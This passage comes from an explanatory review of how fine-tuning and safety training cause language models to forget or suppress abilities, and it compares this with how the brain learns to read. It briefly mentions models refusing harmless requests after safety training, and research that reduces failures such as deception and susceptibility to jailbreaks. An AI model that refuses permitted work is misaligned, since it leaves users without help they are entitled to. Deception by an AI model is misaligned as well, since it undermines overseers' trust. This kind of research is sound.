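| Knowledge | 15.3, 7.7 | 11.7, 10.8 |
| Liberal arts | 5.3, 4.6 | 9.4, 10.3 |
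| Science and technology | 4.4, 9.5 | 6.4, 19.3 |
| Logic | 4.6, 9.0 | 4.8, 28.9 |
| Mathematics | 4.5, 15.9 | 3.3, 35.0 |

The way the tests were grouped makes it hard to conclude that these models became better at reasoning and worse at recalling culture and facts. The culture group contains only two tests, one about sports and one about recommending films. The knowledge group includes counting objects and answering questions about short stories. Most of the factual subjects, such as medicine, law and history, are in the science and liberal arts groups, where the Qwen model lost only about 5%. Harmon and colleagues also grouped tests because their scores showed similar trends, which makes the groups look more different from one another than they otherwise would.

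The gains in mathematics come partly from how the models were tested. Seven of the nine mathematics tests come from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. On MMLU, the base models had to answer immediately, while the models they were compared with could work through the problem first. Harmon and colleagues attribute much of the gain to models using their existing knowledge better.

The comparison is fairer when both models in a pair had already been instruction-tuned, because both got the same kind of prompt. In such a pair, the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 model still improved at mathematics, but by less (6.6% lost, 11.5% gained). It got worse at the culture questions (12.1% lost, 5.7% gained) and better at the knowledge questions (5.7% lost, 13.1% gained). The evidence therefore supports a gain in reasoning fairly well, but not a general loss of facts.

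### What knowledge tests miss

A model can keep its facts and still become harder to use. To test for this, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, adapted 28 existing benchmarks to measure what a model can do, what it does by default and how reliably it carries out instructions. They further trained seven instruction-tuned Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on legal or medical data mixed with general examples.

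After training on legal data, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on a knowledge benchmark and 0.7% higher on following instructions, but 16.4% lower on tasks in other languages, a loss that a narrower test could have missed. These percentages are relative to the starting score, so a 10% fall would take a score from 80 to 72.

Thede and colleagues compared instruction tuning with direct preference optimization (DPO). Instruction tuning lowered the scores by 12.66% on average. DPO lowered them by 2.4% to 2.7%, whether it used its usual data or data matched to the instruction tuning. The result with matched data makes it unlikely that DPO's smaller drop was due only to its training examples.

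Instruction tuning on legal data damaged some models much more than others. Llama models' scores on multilingual tasks fell by up to 29.4%. Gemma models became much more likely to refuse requests that left out something they needed, and their score for complying fell by 54.9%. Their answers also became much shorter. Qwen models changed far less in most respects, but they got worse in other languages.

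Some of this is a change in default behavior rather than lost ability. A lawyer may prefer shorter answers, and a model that writes less by default may still write at length when asked. Thede and colleagues acknowledge that some of the changes are matters of taste, but they include these in their average along with real failures, so the 12.66% is best read as a measure of how much the models' behavior changed. The declines in mathematics, multilingual tasks and multi-turn conversations are closer to what people usually mean by forgetting.

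Replacing the legal mixture with a general collection of the same size reduced the losses in some abilities but increased them in others. DPO after instruction tuning often reversed the losses. In Llama models, it reduced the loss in instruction following from 13.5% to 1.7%. The same models' answers went from covering 14.1% less of the relevant information than the original models' answers to covering 4.8% more. Such quick reversals suggest that at least some of the lost behavior had survived instruction tuning, although the DPO data could also have taught it again.

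### Do larger models forget less?

Harmon and colleagues found that larger models usually lost less. After instruction tuning, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model lost the answers to 8.5% of the questions, and a 32-billion-parameter one lost 6.7%. The gap widens when the loss is measured as a share of the answers each model had really known beforehand. The smaller model lost about 17% of those answers and the larger one about 9%. With s1.1, the loss fell from 7.7% at 7 billion parameters to 3.9% at 32 billion.

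Thede and colleagues found that model size had no consistent effect on forgetting. Yun Luo and colleagues, whose study Harmon and colleagues cite, found that forgetting increased with model size between 1 and 7 billion parameters.

Differences in training recipes may explain part of the disagreement. Most of the models that Harmon and colleagues tested came from developers who chose their own training settings and could adjust them for each model size, whereas Thede and colleagues used one fixed configuration for all their models. Lin and colleagues showed that changing the learning rate can make a difference of 30 points, so a setting that suits a small model but not a large one could easily cancel any advantage of size.

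The two teams also measured different things. Extra capacity may help a model keep answering exam questions correctly, but there is less reason to expect it to preserve how long its replies are or whether it answers vague requests. Thede and colleagues did find that smaller models lost more on some skills that depend more on competence, such as mathematics and citing the right source. They tested seven models from three families, so they had only a few sizes to compare within each family.

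Guessing may explain some of the trend in the other study. Smaller models guess more often, and the correction leaves more false forgetting when accuracy is lower, which could make small models look somewhat more forgetful than they are. Yun Luo and colleagues found the opposite trend, possibly because the larger models in their study started with higher scores and so had more to lose.

### Is the ability still in the network?

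A recovered score is evidence that an ability survived only if the recovery method could not have taught the ability. A new prompt changes no weights, so unless it contains the answer, any ability it recovers must already have been in the model. Retraining is more ambiguous because it can teach the ability afresh, which is why Zheng and colleagues tested their model on questions left out of the retraining. Another control is to give the same retraining to a model that never had the ability. If that model learns just as fast, the recovery is not evidence that the first model had kept anything. A failed recovery doesn't prove erasure either, since a better prompt might have worked.

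The case for suppression in large language models goes back to 2024, when Suhas Kotha and colleagues argued that fine-tuning mainly changes which task a model infers from a prompt. A model trained on all kinds of text must infer from the prompt whether to continue a story, translate a sentence or answer a question. After fine-tuning on one of these tasks, it often infers that task when the prompt calls for another. Kotha and colleagues restored some lost abilities by making prompts less like the fine-tuning data, for instance by translating them from English into another language.

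A team at the University of Illinois later found that lost skills can partly return when a model trains on something else. In *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) taught five new skills, one after another, to a model that answers questions about images, and tested it on eight general benchmarks after each one. Its general scores dropped after it learned to count objects, then partly recovered when it learned to answer medical questions, which have little in common with the benchmarks. The same thing happened when the team taught the skills in other orders.

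Their explanation is that training on counting made the model too likely to produce numbers. They had it caption 100 pictures and recorded the highest probability it gave to any number at each position. One overtrained model captioned a picture "There are 2 photos in the photo". Models that gave numbers higher probabilities tended to have lower general scores (a rank correlation of −0.84). Medical questions call for more varied answers, so training on them would weaken the bias toward numbers.

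That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it pools models from different points in the same training runs, and any two things that grow during training will tend to correlate. Freezing part of the network gave a better test. Each block of a transformer contains a small feed-forward network whose last matrix writes its results into the running state from which the model predicts the next word. When Zhu and colleagues trained all of the feed-forward weights, the model gained 31.1 points on the new skills and lost 15.7 on the general benchmarks by the end of the five tasks. When they froze the last matrix and trained the other feed-forward weights, the model gained 30.5 points and lost 2.1, so changes to that matrix caused most of the loss but were not needed for nearly all of the learning.

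However, later tasks did not restore all of the lost performance. When the team trained the whole language component, the models finished the five tasks 23.3 points below their starting level on the general benchmarks. These experiments don't show how much of that loss a better prompt could have reversed.

### How long does a suppressed ability last?

An unused ability may survive for a long time after it disappears from a model's output. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, measured this with an artificial grammar in which every symbol has several interchangeable expansions. They trained a transformer on the whole grammar and then on sentences that used only half of the rules. The model soon stopped producing sentences that used the other half. But when it was given the start of a sentence containing one of those rules, it still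 interpreted the rule correctly and predicted what came next.

This understanding lasted for orders of magnitude more training steps before it decayed. The number of steps before the model stops using a rule is proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, while the number before it stops understanding the rule is proportional to 1/η². At a tenth of the learning rate, suppression takes ten times as many steps and erosion a hundred times as many. One would expect this if suppression comes from the steady pull of the new data and erosion from random noise in the updates, which adds up more slowly.

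Short fine-tuning at a low learning rate should therefore hide far more of a model's old abilities than it destroys. Luo and colleagues saw the same order of events in a model that they trained on text in two languages and then on only one. In both experiments, though, the later training only left out some of the earlier data and taught nothing new that needed the same weights, so ordinary fine-tuning could well erode old abilities sooner.

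Palit and colleagues worked out what had hidden the old facts in their model, which lost them and then regained many. All the new answers came from one part of the vocabulary, so the first updates pushed the model's internal activity toward that part on every question, old or new. The old facts kept their positions relative to one another, but the model favored the new answers over them. Once the model had learned the new facts individually, the shared push no longer helped, and training largely reversed it.

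They then repeated the experiment on OLMo 2 1B, a real pretrained language model. When the new facts were about invented people with random employers and hometowns, the old facts disappeared and came back as before. When the new facts named the manufacturers of real products, the old facts never came back during training. A product's type gives a clue to its maker, so the shared push kept helping the model predict the new facts, and training did not reverse it.

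Even then, the researchers could restore most of the old facts with a simple edit. They compared each weight matrix before and after fine-tuning and removed the strongest direction of the change. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit involved no training, so the model cannot have relearned the facts. The edit restores a little of the original weights, but a change along one direction per matrix is too simple to rewrite many separate facts. Most of the old facts must therefore still have been in the network. The edit also made the model worse at the new facts.

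### Repairing a fine-tuned model

The simplest repair is to average the weights of the fine-tuned model with those of the original. Abro and Tahir found that this reversed 76.3% of the damage in their models, where 100% would return every damaged score to its original level. But it also removed almost half of the improvements on unrelated tests. Harmon and colleagues had less success with averaging. One of their averaged models often repeated words or phrases and typically gave no final answer. They suspect that long training had moved the weights so far that averaging two good sets need not produce a good one.

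Averaging scales back every part of the change equally, whereas Abro and Tahir try to keep the useful part and delete the rest. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. If the change to a weight matrix were only random noise, no pattern's strength would exceed a limit set by the matrix's size and the amount of noise. Their method keeps the patterns whose strength is clearly above this limit (for a square matrix, more than about 2.86 times the median strength) and discards the others.

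This reversed 80.9% of the damage, kept 73.1% of the improvements on unrelated tests and left the models with 97.3% of their accuracy on the task they had been trained for. The Qwen model that had fallen to 1.1% in mathematics recovered about 88% of its loss, which puts its score at roughly 82%. Plain averaging did slightly better for that model, recovering 92%.

The method uses no examples, so it can't have taught the model mathematics. But it needs a copy of the original model, because it works by putting some of the original weights back. Restoring all of them would recover every original ability, but it wouldn't show what the fine-tuned weights had kept. The repair shows that a large part of the damage is separable from the new skill, but it is weaker evidence than a successful prompt that the old ability survived fine-tuning.

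It also fits awkwardly with the work of Palit and colleagues, who restored old facts by removing the strongest pattern in each weight change. Abro and Tahir's method would keep that pattern as part of the useful signal. Both results can be right, because Palit and colleagues studied facts that a shared push had hidden, while Abro and Tahir studied broad skills after training on a different kind of task. But evidently no single part of a weight change always contains the damage.

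In *HyperRepair*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) leave the fine-tuned weights unchanged and attach a small extra network. This network uses the model's internal activity to correct the final state from which each word is predicted. A gate turns the correction on for general prompts and off for prompts from the model's specialty. The team trained such networks for several fine-tuned models, then trained another network to generate a correction network for a model not used in training, based on how that model's activity on 150 general prompts differed from the original model's.

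HyperRepair raised the models' average score on 15 general benchmarks from about 82% of the original models' average, based on the published scores, to 93.4%. This recovered about three-fifths of what they had lost. The repaired models kept 99.5% of their specialist performance.

Some of the improvement must come from the repairs teaching the models something new. Tang and colleagues trained the repairs on general questions with the correct answers attached, and one repaired Qwen model scored 65.4% on a multiple-choice test where the original model had scored 51.4%. Fine-tuning that model to classify contract clauses had lowered its score on competition mathematics from 39.3% to 3.6%, and the repair raised it to 39.4%. The network added for the repair has fewer than 10 million parameters, about 0.13% of the model's size, and could hardly solve such problems by itself, so most of the mathematical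 ability must have survived the fine-tuning. The same model recovered only part of its coding ability, going from 22.0% to 34.8% on a test where the original had scored 56.1%. The rest may have been erased, or this kind of correction may be unable to recover it.

The team fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights frozen, so it is less surprising that their mathematical ability survived. Anyone who still has the LoRA correction as a separate file can switch it off for general prompts and get the original model back in full.

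## How far does the comparison with reading hold, and what does it predict?

No one has shown that people who can read recognize faces less well than people who can't, but fine-tuning can lower a language model's scores by dozens of points. This contrast explains little by itself, because brains and language models differ in so many ways. A closer comparison is with artificial networks that must recognize faces, objects and words with a single set of connections, a task similar to the brain's.

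### Vision networks that learn faces, objects and words

In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (2022), Dobs, Martinez and colleagues trained one network to tell people's faces apart and another to name objects. Each network did poorly at the other's task. The features a network learns for objects evidently don't work well for faces, so a network that does both tasks needs some features of each kind.

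When the researchers trained one network on both tasks, it developed separate systems for faces and objects, although they had not designed it to. Other visual categories also separated, to varying degrees. The split probably arises because the tasks need different features.

Dividing a network into separate pathways by design may improve its performance. In *Understanding Cortical Streams from a Computational Perspective*, Han and Sereno (2024) describe networks that had to report the identities and locations of several objects. Networks with a separate pathway for each task trained faster and became more accurate than single-pathway networks with the same number of neurons. They also had fewer weights. Two fully connected layers of 200 neurons have 40,000 weights between them, but splitting them into two pathways with 100 neurons per layer leaves only 20,000. A shortage of weights therefore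 can't explain why the single-pathway networks did worse. However, Han and Sereno had trained each pathway on its own task and then frozen it, which may account for part of the advantage.

Neither task in these experiments was learned late, as reading is. Agrawal and Dehaene came closer to a child's experience in *Cracking the neural code for word recognition in convolutional neural networks* (2024). They first trained a small network, with layers named after stages of the visual cortex, on about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They then added outputs for 1,000 written words and retrained the entire network on the photographs together with 1.3 million pictures of words. About half of the second stage was therefore replay of the original photographs.

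Learning words had almost no effect on the networks' recognition of objects, even though up to a fifth of the units in the last layer before the output came to prefer words. Networks trained only on photographs named 36.8% of test photographs correctly, and those that had also learned words named 36.4%. The difference is no larger than the variation the researchers reported among the word-trained networks, which recognized between 87.5% and 95.5% of the test words, depending on the language. Of the 512 units in that last layer, the number that preferred words rose from about 4 to between 40 and 100.

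A unit counted as preferring words if it responded much more strongly to them than to faces, houses, bodies and tools. Agrawal and Dehaene point out that a unit tuned to the letter O might also respond to a ball. So a unit labelled "word-selective", like a voxel with that label in a brain scan, may still contribute to other things.

The experiment is an incomplete test of crowding out. Agrawal and Dehaene don't report a version trained without the photographs, so we can't tell how much of the old skill replaying them preserved. They measured how well the networks named objects, but not how well the networks told faces apart. The networks were also unlikely to show the one loss seen in human readers, a weaker tendency to treat mirror images as the same. Developers often teach networks to ignore left-right differences by flipping some training photographs, but Agrawal and Dehaene left this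 step out because it would have produced mirror-image words.

van Vliet, Rinkinen and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional networks can model the functional modulation of the MEG responses*, retrained an image network on pictures of 10,000 written Finnish words, and it recognized more than 99% of the words in new pictures. They judged it by how well activity in its layers matched MEG recordings from readers, which is no guide to how well it could still name objects. The nearest evidence on that point is the small image network that Trivedi and Melwani trained on ten tasks in a row, whose accuracy on the first task fell to zero. The two networks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap between a loss of 0.4 points and a total loss is what one would expect if the old photographs did most of the protecting.

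None of these networks is a close copy of the visual system. Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, compared networks with MEG recordings of people looking at faces, objects and objects that happen to look like faces. They tested whether pictures that produced similar activity in a network also did so in people. The best correlation was 0.14, and training on faces as well as objects didn't raise it. MEG is noisy, so no model could score close to 1, but this is still weak support for using such a network as a model of the brain. However, only the network trained on both tasks resembled people in relying on features such as eyes when it mistook an object for a face.

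### Old experience keeps arriving

A child who is learning to read still sees faces, cups and trees all day. For an artificial network, this would be a lot of replay of old data, whereas fine-tuning usually stops the old data altogether. The fairest machine comparison is therefore the kind of mixed training that Agrawal and Dehaene used, in which the network also lost almost none of its earlier abilities. Much of the apparent advantage of brains over language models may come from this continued exposure to old material.

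But people also remember things they haven't encountered for years. The best-known explanation is the theory of complementary learning systems, which McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) set out in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*. The theory starts from evidence about patients with damage to the hippocampus, deep in the temporal lobe, and the areas around it. After surgeons removed much of this system from a patient known as HM, he could hardly form new memories of events. He had also lost memories from the weeks and months before the operation, but older ones seemed intact.

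The theory bases its explanation of this pattern on how artificial networks learn. A network that learns by adjusting shared connections can discover the structure common to many experiences, but only if it learns each one gradually and interleaves it with the others. If it learns something new quickly and in isolation, it overwrites what it learned before. Yet people remember some events after a single exposure. McClelland and colleagues propose that the hippocampus quickly stores a new experience in its own connections, then reactivates it many times in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, interleaved with other experiences. Each time, the cortical connections change a little. Eventually the cortex holds the memory by itself, which is why damage to the hippocampus spares old memories.

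Some of the best evidence for the theory comes from animals that had surgery at different times after learning something. In one experiment, rats learned to fear a place where they had received shocks. Rats that lost the hippocampus within a day showed no sign of remembering, but rats that had the same operation later remembered much better. This suggests that the cortex gained something during the wait. If the hippocampus and the cortex had each stored a copy at the start, and the hippocampal copy had simply faded sooner, the cortical copy could only have weakened with time, and a longer wait before surgery could not have improved the rats' memory.

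*Sleep prevents catastrophic forgetting in spiking neural networks* tests a related idea in a simulation. The network learned one task, then a second, and forgot the first. When it trained on the first task again, with periods of simulated sleep in between, it relearned that task and kept the second. The simulated sleep resembles the method of Marek and colleagues, whose language model generated its own examples of earlier tasks.

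Later research has made it less clear which part of the brain does what. People can also learn the structure of a set of experiences within minutes, and the hippocampus seems to be involved, according to *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus*. This finding doesn't weaken the argument for interleaving.

The theory may matter less for reading than for memories of events. McClelland and colleagues note that patients with hippocampal damage can still learn skills gradually, including reading mirror-reversed print. If the visual side of ordinary reading is similar, the cortex can learn it directly, because a child's daily surroundings already mix new examples with familiar ones. The hippocampus would be needed mainly for things the child doesn't keep seeing.

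### Other protections in the brain

People can keep two tasks apart even when they practice one at a time. In the two-gardens experiment, they did better that way than when they alternated between tasks. Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, reproduced this pattern by changing two things in a standard network. They made the signal for the current task fade slowly, so some of it carried over into the next trial and frequent switching blurred the two tasks together. They also added a Hebbian learning step, which strengthens connections between units that are active at the same time. This tied each task signal to its own set of hidden units, so training on one task did not disrupt the other.

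If brains do something similar, they have a protection that most language models lack, and a person's resistance to forgetting is poor evidence of what fine-tuning will do to a model. But the protection is far from complete. Of the people Holton and colleagues taught two similar rules, 47.5% mostly applied the new rule when they returned to the old plants. These people had been better than the others at extending the first rule to a plant whose winter position they had never been told (81% accuracy against 69%), but were worse at remembering individual positions. The researchers produced the same two patterns in artificial networks by changing the size of the starting weights. Networks with small starting weights reused the same internal directions for both rules and switched to the new rule completely. Networks with larger starting weights had only a 0.20 probability of using the wrong rule.

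Anatomy also limits where reading can do damage. The word area develops in cortex that previously had only weak preferences and is connected to language areas. Gradient descent can alter every weight in a network, including those that old tasks depend on most. Yet when Agrawal and Dehaene trained every weight, the units that preferred words remained a minority and appeared mostly in the later layers. In the French network, they made up 0.02% of the first layer and 13.6% of the last. Old examples in the training mix can therefore partly substitute for the brain's anatomical limits, because they correct any step that damages the old task. Once training no longer includes old examples, nothing steers the updates toward weights that matter little to the old task.

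The two fields also measure different things. Most studies of reading measure where the brain responds to words, faces or limbs, and few test whether readers have lost any abilities. Most studies of language models compare test scores and don't examine the model's internal workings. The Stanford finding that limb-selective cortex halved therefore isn't comparable to a model's accuracy falling by half, because it describes a change in how a region responds, not a loss of performance.

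### Four predictions for language models

**Safety training should do little harm to a model's existing capabilities if the old data stay in the training mix, except where the new and old behavior conflict.** Fine-tuning usually adds little information compared with what a large model can store, so most of the damage should come from overwriting, which continued training on old data prevents. This assumes the model has some spare capacity. A developer could test the prediction by training one copy of a model on safety examples mixed with old data and another on the old data alone, for equally long. The prediction is wrong if the first copy is clearly worse at, say, mathematics, and neither more old data nor a lower learning rate closes the gap.

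Researchers could use the exception for conflicting demands to explain away any result unless they identify the conflicts in advance. To do that, they would have to name pairs of similar requests that call for different answers, such as the same question about a lethal dose from a nurse and from a poisoner. If the capability loss disappears when the prompt makes clear who is asking, conflict is a good explanation for it.

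The reading evidence supports this prediction, but the prediction doesn't depend on it. Readers show no loss in recognizing faces, and their one established impairment comes from a conflict over mirror images. That impairment spreads from letters to pictures, and by analogy, safety training may make a model wary of some harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. However, the brain's other protections could explain why readers show no loss in recognizing faces, even if continued practice played no part. The experiments with artificial networks are better evidence because researchers could add replay and keep everything else the same.

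**Unlearning should do the most harm to knowledge that shares features with its target.** Suppose a method removes a single direction u, of length 1, from a layer's activity h:

h′ = h − (u · h)u.

If another feature has direction d, also of length 1, and overlaps with u by c = d · u, its readout falls from 1 to 1 − c². Two unrelated features in a layer of 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03, so the loss is about 0.1%. The loss is 25% with an overlap of 0.5 and 64% with an overlap of 0.8. Real unlearning methods change a model in more complicated ways, but the same problem arises if the target and its neighbors rely on the same features.

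*Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning* reaches a similar conclusion for simple linear networks. Transfer and retention were both catastrophically poor when two tasks used similar input features but needed different outputs. Tasks with different features and similar outputs did relatively little harm. Unlearning deliberately creates the harmful combination, because the model must change its response to the target but keep its responses to closely related questions. In *The effects of task similarity during representation learning*, people and an artificial network both showed interference when two tasks were similar but not identical.

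A fair test would rank subjects by their similarity to the one to be unlearned before any unlearning begins. If a model that has unlearned virology loses as much French history as immunology, the prediction is wrong, unless the method damaged the whole model. Researchers would also have to compare facts that were about equally well learned beforehand, since weakly learned facts may be easier to disturb. This prediction rests on the machine evidence, because learning to read adds a skill and none of the human studies trained anyone to forget one.

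**Trade-offs between skills should shrink as models grow, and should affect rare skills first.** This follows from Huang and colleagues' ranking, in which a network short of capacity drops the features with the lowest utility. The prediction applies to skills that a model learns together, so a larger model won't necessarily forget less when a developer fine-tunes it with badly chosen settings. Because utility depends on more than frequency, rare skills have to be compared with common skills of similar complexity.

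To test this, one could train models of several sizes on the same mixture, then repeat the training with a larger share of one subject but the same total amount of data. If performance on the other subjects falls as much in the large models as in the small ones, size doesn't help in the way the theory requires. If common skills decline before equally complex rare ones, the ranking is wrong.

Researchers can't use reading to test the effect of size, because they can't enlarge a child's visual cortex. Reading studies are also a poor test of the claim about rare skills, because they have mostly looked for losses in face recognition. People see faces so often that this should be among the last skills to suffer. A better human test would use something that people seldom need to recognize but could already recognize before they learned to read.

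**The amount of internal change should be a poor guide to lost ability.** The most direct support comes from reading, which changes the visual cortex's responses with no known loss in recognizing faces. The evidence from machines is stronger because researchers can measure both internal changes and behavior in the same network, as Agrawal and Dehaene did with word units and Braun and colleagues did in their elephant example.

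Some internal measurements may still be useful. In the networks Holton and colleagues compared, forgetting depended on whether the two tasks shared directions. The angle between the directions used for the old plants and those used for the new ones averaged about half a degree in networks that forgot the old rule and 75 degrees in those that mostly kept it. Both kinds of network had learned both tasks successfully, so a test at the end of training on the second rule would have missed the difference.

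The prediction would fail if a preselected measure of change in a network's internal activity could forecast lost abilities about as well as direct tests of those abilities, across different tasks and training methods. A measure that worked within only one training method would be weaker evidence against the prediction. In the experiments by Rofin and colleagues, for instance, larger changes in internal activity accompanied greater loss of abilities, but a higher learning rate could have increased both.

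## Does safety training cost capability, and does other training cost safety?

AI researchers call the drawbacks of making a system safe, such as longer development or weaker performance, the "alignment tax". Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The idea originally covered more than lost ability. In a 2017 essay on the reading list of EA Forum's *alignment tax*, Yudkowsky argued that aligning an advanced AI would add significantly to its development time. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) used the term for a loss of performance, reflecting a concern that aligned models may be weaker than raw ones.

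Training a model on other skills can also make it less safe. For example, a safe model trained to solve mathematics problems may become more likely to answer dangerous requests.

### Losses in early assistants

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned the text predictor GPT-3 into InstructGPT, an early assistant. They first trained it on demonstrations of good answers, then used reinforcement learning to favor answers that people would prefer. People liked the new model's answers much more, but it had become worse at reading comprehension and translation. The researchers then repeated the reinforcement learning while also training on pretraining text, a form of replay.

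The table gives scores for the largest version, which has 175 billion parameters. SQuADv2 and DROP are reading tests. "With examples" means the prompt included some solved questions.

| Test | GPT-3 | After demonstrations | After reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, with examples | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| French to English, with examples | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
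| DROP, with examples | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP, without examples | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |

With examples in the prompt, replay recovered all of the loss on SQuADv2 and about three-quarters of it on the other two tests. Without examples, it hardly helped on DROP, and the model stayed 12 points below GPT-3. The same model was only 2 points behind when the prompt included examples, so most of the remaining loss was suppression. Replay also doubled the training time.

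Ouyang and colleagues tried a stronger KL penalty as a simpler remedy. On a model with 1.3 billion parameters, even 100 times the usual penalty did not undo the losses, and it made the assistant's answers worse. The penalty applied to answers to users' requests, not to pretraining text. The result fits the proof in *RL Forgets!* that a small KL divergence on the new task's inputs protects old abilities only if the old inputs are similar to the new ones.

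InstructGPT's training prioritized helpfulness, so these losses came mostly from learning to follow instructions. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained OpenLLaMA-3B, which has public pretraining data, using preferences about both helpfulness and harmlessness. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse, while performance on common-sense questions improved at first and then declined.

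They compared remedies by plotting the reward against the scores on old tasks. Every remedy reduced the forgetting but also lowered the reward. The best trade-off came from averaging the weights from before and after reinforcement learning. Replay did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks, even with four times as much pretraining text as preference data. The researchers suggest that the replayed text was still too little, because it covered only about 0.01% of the pretraining text. Averaging only the lower layers improved both the reward and the old skills, so at least part of the forgetting was not necessary for the reward.

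### What reasoning models lose

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained the reasoning model s1.1-32B on 1,000 harmful questions with safe answers. In one version of the data, DirectRefusal, each answer is a short, fixed passage of reasoning followed by a refusal. The other version uses examples from SafeChain, a dataset with long chains of reasoning.

Training s1.1-32B on the DirectRefusal safety dataset cut its share of harmful answers from 60.4% to 0.8%, but its average accuracy on three math and science tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5%. Training it on SafeChain instead cut harmful answers only to 30.8%, and accuracy fell to 56.3%. The model that s1.1-32B was built from scored 40.8% on the same tests before any reasoning training, so DirectRefusal removed or hid more ability than the reasoning training had added.

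*SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which proposes a reinforcement learning method for avoiding this loss, defines the safety tax as

tax = reasoning score before safety training − reasoning score after it,

whenever that difference is positive. The definition attributes the whole drop to safety training, but safety may not be what causes it. When Huang, Hu and colleagues trained another model, LIMO32B, on SafeChain, its accuracy on a science test fell by 8 points while its share of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%. The model paid the tax and became no safer. A better control would be a second copy of the model, trained for equally long on harmless questions with answers in the same style.

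The training settings may also have made the loss larger than necessary. Huang, Hu and colleagues used no ordinary data and a learning rate of 0.00005, ten times the higher rate in the MedCalc experiments, which had already caused severe forgetting. Suitable rates differ between models, but these settings would probably cause a lot of overwriting.

Some of the loss could also be suppression. DirectRefusal trains a model to think briefly, and a model that does the same in mathematics will get hard problems wrong even if it could still solve them by thinking for longer. Counting only correct answers doesn't distinguish suppression from lost ability.

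### Can safety training cost less?

DeepSeek32B, one of the models in the same study, lost only 1 point on the science test after training on SafeChain, whose answers came from a closely related model. The researchers guessed that safety data does less damage when it resembles what the model itself would have written.

In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this by having a smaller model, s1.1-7B, rewrite three safety datasets in its own words before training on them. Everything else stayed the same. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and gave safe answers to 38.3% of harmful requests. The table gives both percentages after training.

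| Safety data | As written: reasoning, safety | Rewritten: reasoning, safety |
|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5, 99.5 | 48.7, 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7, 98.4 | 44.1, 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1, 98.4 | 42.3, 98.4 |

Training on DirectRefusal lowered the model's score on one mathematics test from 81.4% to 10.2%, while training on the rewritten version lowered it to 65.6%. Both versions made the model about equally safe, so most of the loss from DirectRefusal was not necessary for teaching it to refuse. That loss probably occurred because unlikely tokens produce larger updates, as in other fine-tuning. Even with the rewritten version, the model was 9 to 16 points worse at reasoning than before. Xie and colleagues used the same high learning rate as the earlier study.

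Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, instead remove the part of each update that conflicts with general ability. They compute gradients on small sets of general examples and collect the directions of these gradients, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others, in a matrix U. They then change the safety gradient g to

g′ = g − U(Uᵀg).

In the earlier example with two weights, suppose the safety gradient is (1, 1) and the gradient for general ability points along the first weight. The method then changes only the second weight. To a first approximation, this leaves the loss on the general examples unchanged. However, the approximation ignores curvature, and the method protects only abilities that the general examples represent.

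The projection raised the average gain over the starting model from 34.0% to 42.7% for a Qwen model and from 19.7% to 33.0% for a Llama model. Those averages combine safety with knowledge and helpfulness, so they don't show how much ability the method preserved. Sun and colleagues say that interference between gradients is only one source of the tax. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) found a related pattern in mathematics problems in several languages. Training all the weights for safety changed performance most, LoRA changed it less, and updating only the parts of the network most involved in safety changed it least.

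Developers can also include safety data from the start of training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added synthetic examples about alignment to the pretraining mixture and reported only a marginal effect on general capabilities. This would be expected if most of the capability loss comes from doing safety training after the model has stopped training on its earlier data.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026) had AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten failures, such as deception and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). The agents substantially reduced all ten in small open models. They were not allowed to copy a stronger model, and 74% of their methods used text generated by the model being trained. Using such text may have helped limit forgetting.

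The researchers measured capability and rejected any method that made a model significantly worse at MMLU's exam questions, school mathematics or following instructions. Some ideas from experienced human researchers failed this check.

The check was fairly loose, though. A method failed only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on one of the tests was entirely below the original model's. On a test with 500 questions and a score of about 60%, each interval would extend about 4 points either way, so a model could lose 8 points and still pass. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that their methods may have harmed abilities they didn't measure. The three tests also provide little evidence of whether a model now refuses harmless requests. The researchers added a check for that when they moved to larger models.

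Recent open models show how much the loss of capability depends on the training recipe. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) tested models in 101 languages before and after post-training, using a test on which guessing scores 50%. Gemma 4 lost 9.5 points and Qwen 3.5 lost 1.0. The loss was double that of the previous generation for Gemma and half for Qwen. These figures cover all post-training, and safety training is only part of that. They support the advice in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, to measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

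### When alignment improves performance

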